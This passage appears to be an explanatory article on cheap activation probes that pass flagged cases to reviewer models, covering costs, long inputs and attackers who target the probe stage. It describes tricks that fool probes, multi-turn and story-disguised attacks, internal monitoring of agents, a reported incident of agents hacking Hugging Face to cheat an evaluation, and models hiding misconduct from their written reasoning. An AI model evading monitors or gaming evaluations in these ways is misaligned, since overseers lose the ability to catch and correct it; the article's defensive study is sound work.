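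False alarms matter a lot when harm is rare, so the researchers measured the share of harmful prompts caught at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% instead of using the ordinary AUC. They gave the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. The table compares the methods with separate classifiers of different sizes. It shows the computation each one needs as a percentage of what the assistant itself needs.

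| Method | Extra computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the average of all activations | 0.1% | Below a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.1% | Between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question about biological harm | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer, after the same question | 4.25% | About the same as a separate model costing 25% |

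To make the retrained layer, the researchers copied the assistant's last layer and trained the copy to complete a sentence about the prompt with "harmful" or "not". It reuses the output of all the earlier layers. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one.

Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret, so the compute figures for the retrained layer and for the two probes listed at 0.1% are only illustrative. For the probes, 0.1% is a high estimate, given the operation counts in "What a readout costs compared with generated text".

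The researchers then built cascades in which the reviewer was a full-size model trained as a classifier, which takes as much compute to run as the assistant. By the formula above, such a cascade uses less than a tenth of the compute needed to review everything if a probe using 0.1% passes on less than 9.9% of prompts, or if the retrained layer passes on less than 5.75%. Both stayed below these limits with no significant loss of performance. The retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the moving-average probe did better when the total compute budget was below 5%. This is unsurprising because the retrained layer alone uses 4.25%, which leaves little for the reviewer.

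Some cascades did slightly better than the full-size classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this happens because the two stages make different mistakes. A lenient first stage removes many harmless prompts that the second stage would have wrongly flagged, but few of the harmful ones.

Several of the study's design choices limit how far these results apply. It covers one kind of harm and tests detection from prompts alone, without the replies. Its harmless test data included prompts that only look dangerous, so false positive rates should be lower on ordinary traffic. The separate models might also have done better with more training, which the researchers say could make them the better choice.

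McKenzie and colleagues had less success with a vaguer target, high-stakes conversations such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations and labelled both the training and test data. The test data came from six existing collections, including medical notes and mental-health posts. The mean AUC on the test data was above 0.91, but the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. A probe like this would miss 570 of the 1,000 frauds in the shop's million conversations.

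The researchers suggest accepting a false positive rate of 20% to 40% when a flag only triggers another check. The probe then catches far more, but at 20% the reviewer has to read about 200,000 of the million conversations, so the cascade costs at least a fifth as much as reviewing them all. The measured savings were smaller, with cascades typically costing a third to a half as much as the reviewer alone for the same performance. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters did as well reviewing only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain as it did reviewing every case.

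The probe takes about a millionth of the computation of the language models that McKenzie and colleagues compared it with. This hardly matters in a cascade, because nearly all the computation comes from *f* × *c*₂. To reduce the total, it is better to look for a probe with fewer false alarms, even if it takes a thousand times as much computation as a linear one.

### High scores or uncertain ones

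Cunningham and colleagues sent every prompt that scored above a threshold to the reviewer. The other two groups sent only cases where the probe was uncertain, reasoning that a reviewer adds little when the probe is clearly right.

McKenzie and colleagues ranked the conversations by probe score, had a reviewer model check those closest to the median, and averaged the probe's and reviewer's scores for each checked conversation. Even weak reviewers helped. A fine-tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters did worse alone than the probe did, but the two together beat either one, which again suggests that they make different mistakes. No cascade did better than running the best reviewer, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, on every conversation.

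However, half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so the median score fell roughly at the boundary between the two groups. In a shop where 0.1% of conversations are fraudulent, the median conversation is an honest one. Under the same rule, the reviewer would read thousands of routine questions about delivery times and never see the highest-scoring conversations. The shop should instead centre the range on the score at which it would otherwise raise an alarm.

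Kramár and colleagues chose the range directly by setting two thresholds. Their system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is at or below *t*₀, treats it as an attack if the score is at or above *t*₁, and sends everything in between to a Gemini model. This saves the cost of reviewing obvious attacks, but it also leaves the highest scores unchecked. If 0.05% of the shop's honest customers scored at or above *t*₁, the shop would accuse about 500 of them without a review.

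The test measured how well the system recognised requests for help with cyberattacks. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors, weighted by seriousness, than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. When the probe passed 8% of prompts to a language model, the cascade made fewer errors than either did alone. However, the uncertainty is large and most of the confidence intervals overlap. The results are good evidence that a cascade can match Flash at a small fraction of the cost, but only weak evidence that it is more accurate.

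Combining the probe with Flash might help because each does better on a different kind of attack. On attacks disguised with publicly known jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. But a cascade sends Flash only the prompts whose probe scores fall between the thresholds, so Flash can't catch a story that the probe confidently scores as harmless.

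Flash outperformed Pro, the more expensive reviewer, at every cost level, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning. Pro raised fewer false alarms but missed 16% of short attacks, compared with 9% for Flash.

### What long inputs broke

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several large software projects. To test probes on such prompts, Kramár and colleagues combined ordinary coding requests with public code to make harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They built long attacks in a similar way, putting the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. Except in one comparison, they trained the probes only on shorter prompts.

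| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Attention within short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

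The mean and the attention probe failed because the harmless tokens diluted the attack. Kramár and colleagues say the attention probe raised too many false alarms, but in these results it raised none on long prompts and missed most of the attacks. The moving average, which had worked well in Anthropic's study, found nearly all the long attacks but flagged one in seven long harmless prompts. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about computer security.

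Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but made training 22 times more expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The researchers preferred to change the pooling. Their chosen probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the highest, so distant tokens can't dilute an attack. It did almost as well on long prompts without being trained on any.

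They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, AlphaEvolve tested about 2,500 designs and closed roughly half the gap between that probe and the best possible performance. Its designs also came to take maximums over tokens, much like the researchers' own. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts.

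False alarms on long inputs are particularly expensive in a cascade because the reviewer has to read every token. Suppose 1,000 of the shop's million conversations each include 900,000 tokens of attached documents, and the rest have 1,000 tokens each. The long conversations then contain 47% of all tokens. If the probe flags 1% of the short conversations and 13.6% of the long ones, the reviewer reads about 10 million tokens of short conversations and 122 million tokens of long ones. With the windowed probe, the reviewer would read only about 11 million tokens of long conversations. The *f* in the cost formula should therefore be the share of tokens flagged rather than the share of conversations.

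Even with the changed pooling, the selected probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash did. In these conversations, the early messages look innocent and the harmful purpose emerges gradually, so there may be no short window in which it stands out.

### Attackers who aim at the cheap stage

People who want a harmful answer will reword their prompt until they get one. In a cascade, they only have to get past the probe, which is the weaker classifier, because prompts it passes as harmless never reach the reviewer.

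McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe on about 100 handwritten prompts, and some of the errors they found would be easy to exploit. Jokes could lower the score of a high-stakes request, and so could putting a harmless request before it, such as one for a three-day plan for Barcelona. Prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering" also misled the probe. It wrongly flagged a message about using an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". These are individual examples and don't show how often such tricks work.

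The attackers in Anthropic's 2025 study were trying to defeat other classifiers on other models and knew nothing about the probes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore warn that the results could be worse under direct attack, and that probes could suffer more than separate classifiers because probes are part of the model being attacked. A small loss of accuracy on ordinary data could also give attackers a large advantage if it makes the first stage easier to fool. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

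The shop could make such attacks riskier by sending a random 1% of unflagged conversations to the reviewer, which would roughly double the number of reviews. A fraudster who had found a wording that the probe always passes would have a 63% chance of being reviewed at least once in 100 attempts. This could expose a trick that people use repeatedly, but it would do little against someone who needs to succeed only once.

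### Cascades at the large laboratories

Google's probes for Gemini read one middle layer and check only the user's messages. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, a successor to the system that the company's 2025 study tried to make cheaper to run, also starts with probes and passes suspicious cases to a language model. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a review on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's probes read every layer and check the user's message together with the reply. They look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they performed well against deliberate attacks, which partly answers the main doubt about the earlier study.

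The results don't show that Anthropic's design is better than Google's, because cyberattacks are harder to recognise. A security engineer who tests a company's own network may ask the same questions as a criminal. According to the review, both systems look for harmful users, and neither deals with a model that learns during training to evade the probe.

Developers now use probes to monitor their own models as well. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for agents inside the company, meant to let staff step in before an incident gets worse. "Layer 0" consists of activation probes. The layers above it are a model that reviews the agents' work, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and has people try to defeat it. It also audits current internal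 traffic, because tests on known incidents can't reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody has noticed yet.

Agents also make speed more important. Goodfire cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to learn how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. A monitor that reads the transcript the next morning can help explain such an attack but can't stop it. A probe can produce a score while the agent is still writing, and only the flagged actions have to wait for a reviewer.

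Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand neural networks completely. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work that could help with safety now or within about 18 months, including monitoring for misconduct that a model doesn't put into words.

One reason for the shift is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that read activations directly.

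This trend strengthens the case for readouts but creates a problem for cascades whose reviewer reads only text. Suppose the assistant approves a refund that it internally represents as improper, and neither its reasoning nor its message shows this. The probe correctly flags the conversation, the reviewer finds nothing wrong with the text, and the shop pays the refund. If the reviewer's verdict is always final, the cascade catches only misconduct visible in both the activations and the text, and discards the cases where a readout is most useful.

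Averaging the two scores, as McKenzie and colleagues did, would let a very high probe score outweigh a reviewer's mild doubt. The shop could also let the reviewer look up the order and the courier's record. The reviewer could then discover that the refund was improper even if the assistant never wrote anything suspicious.
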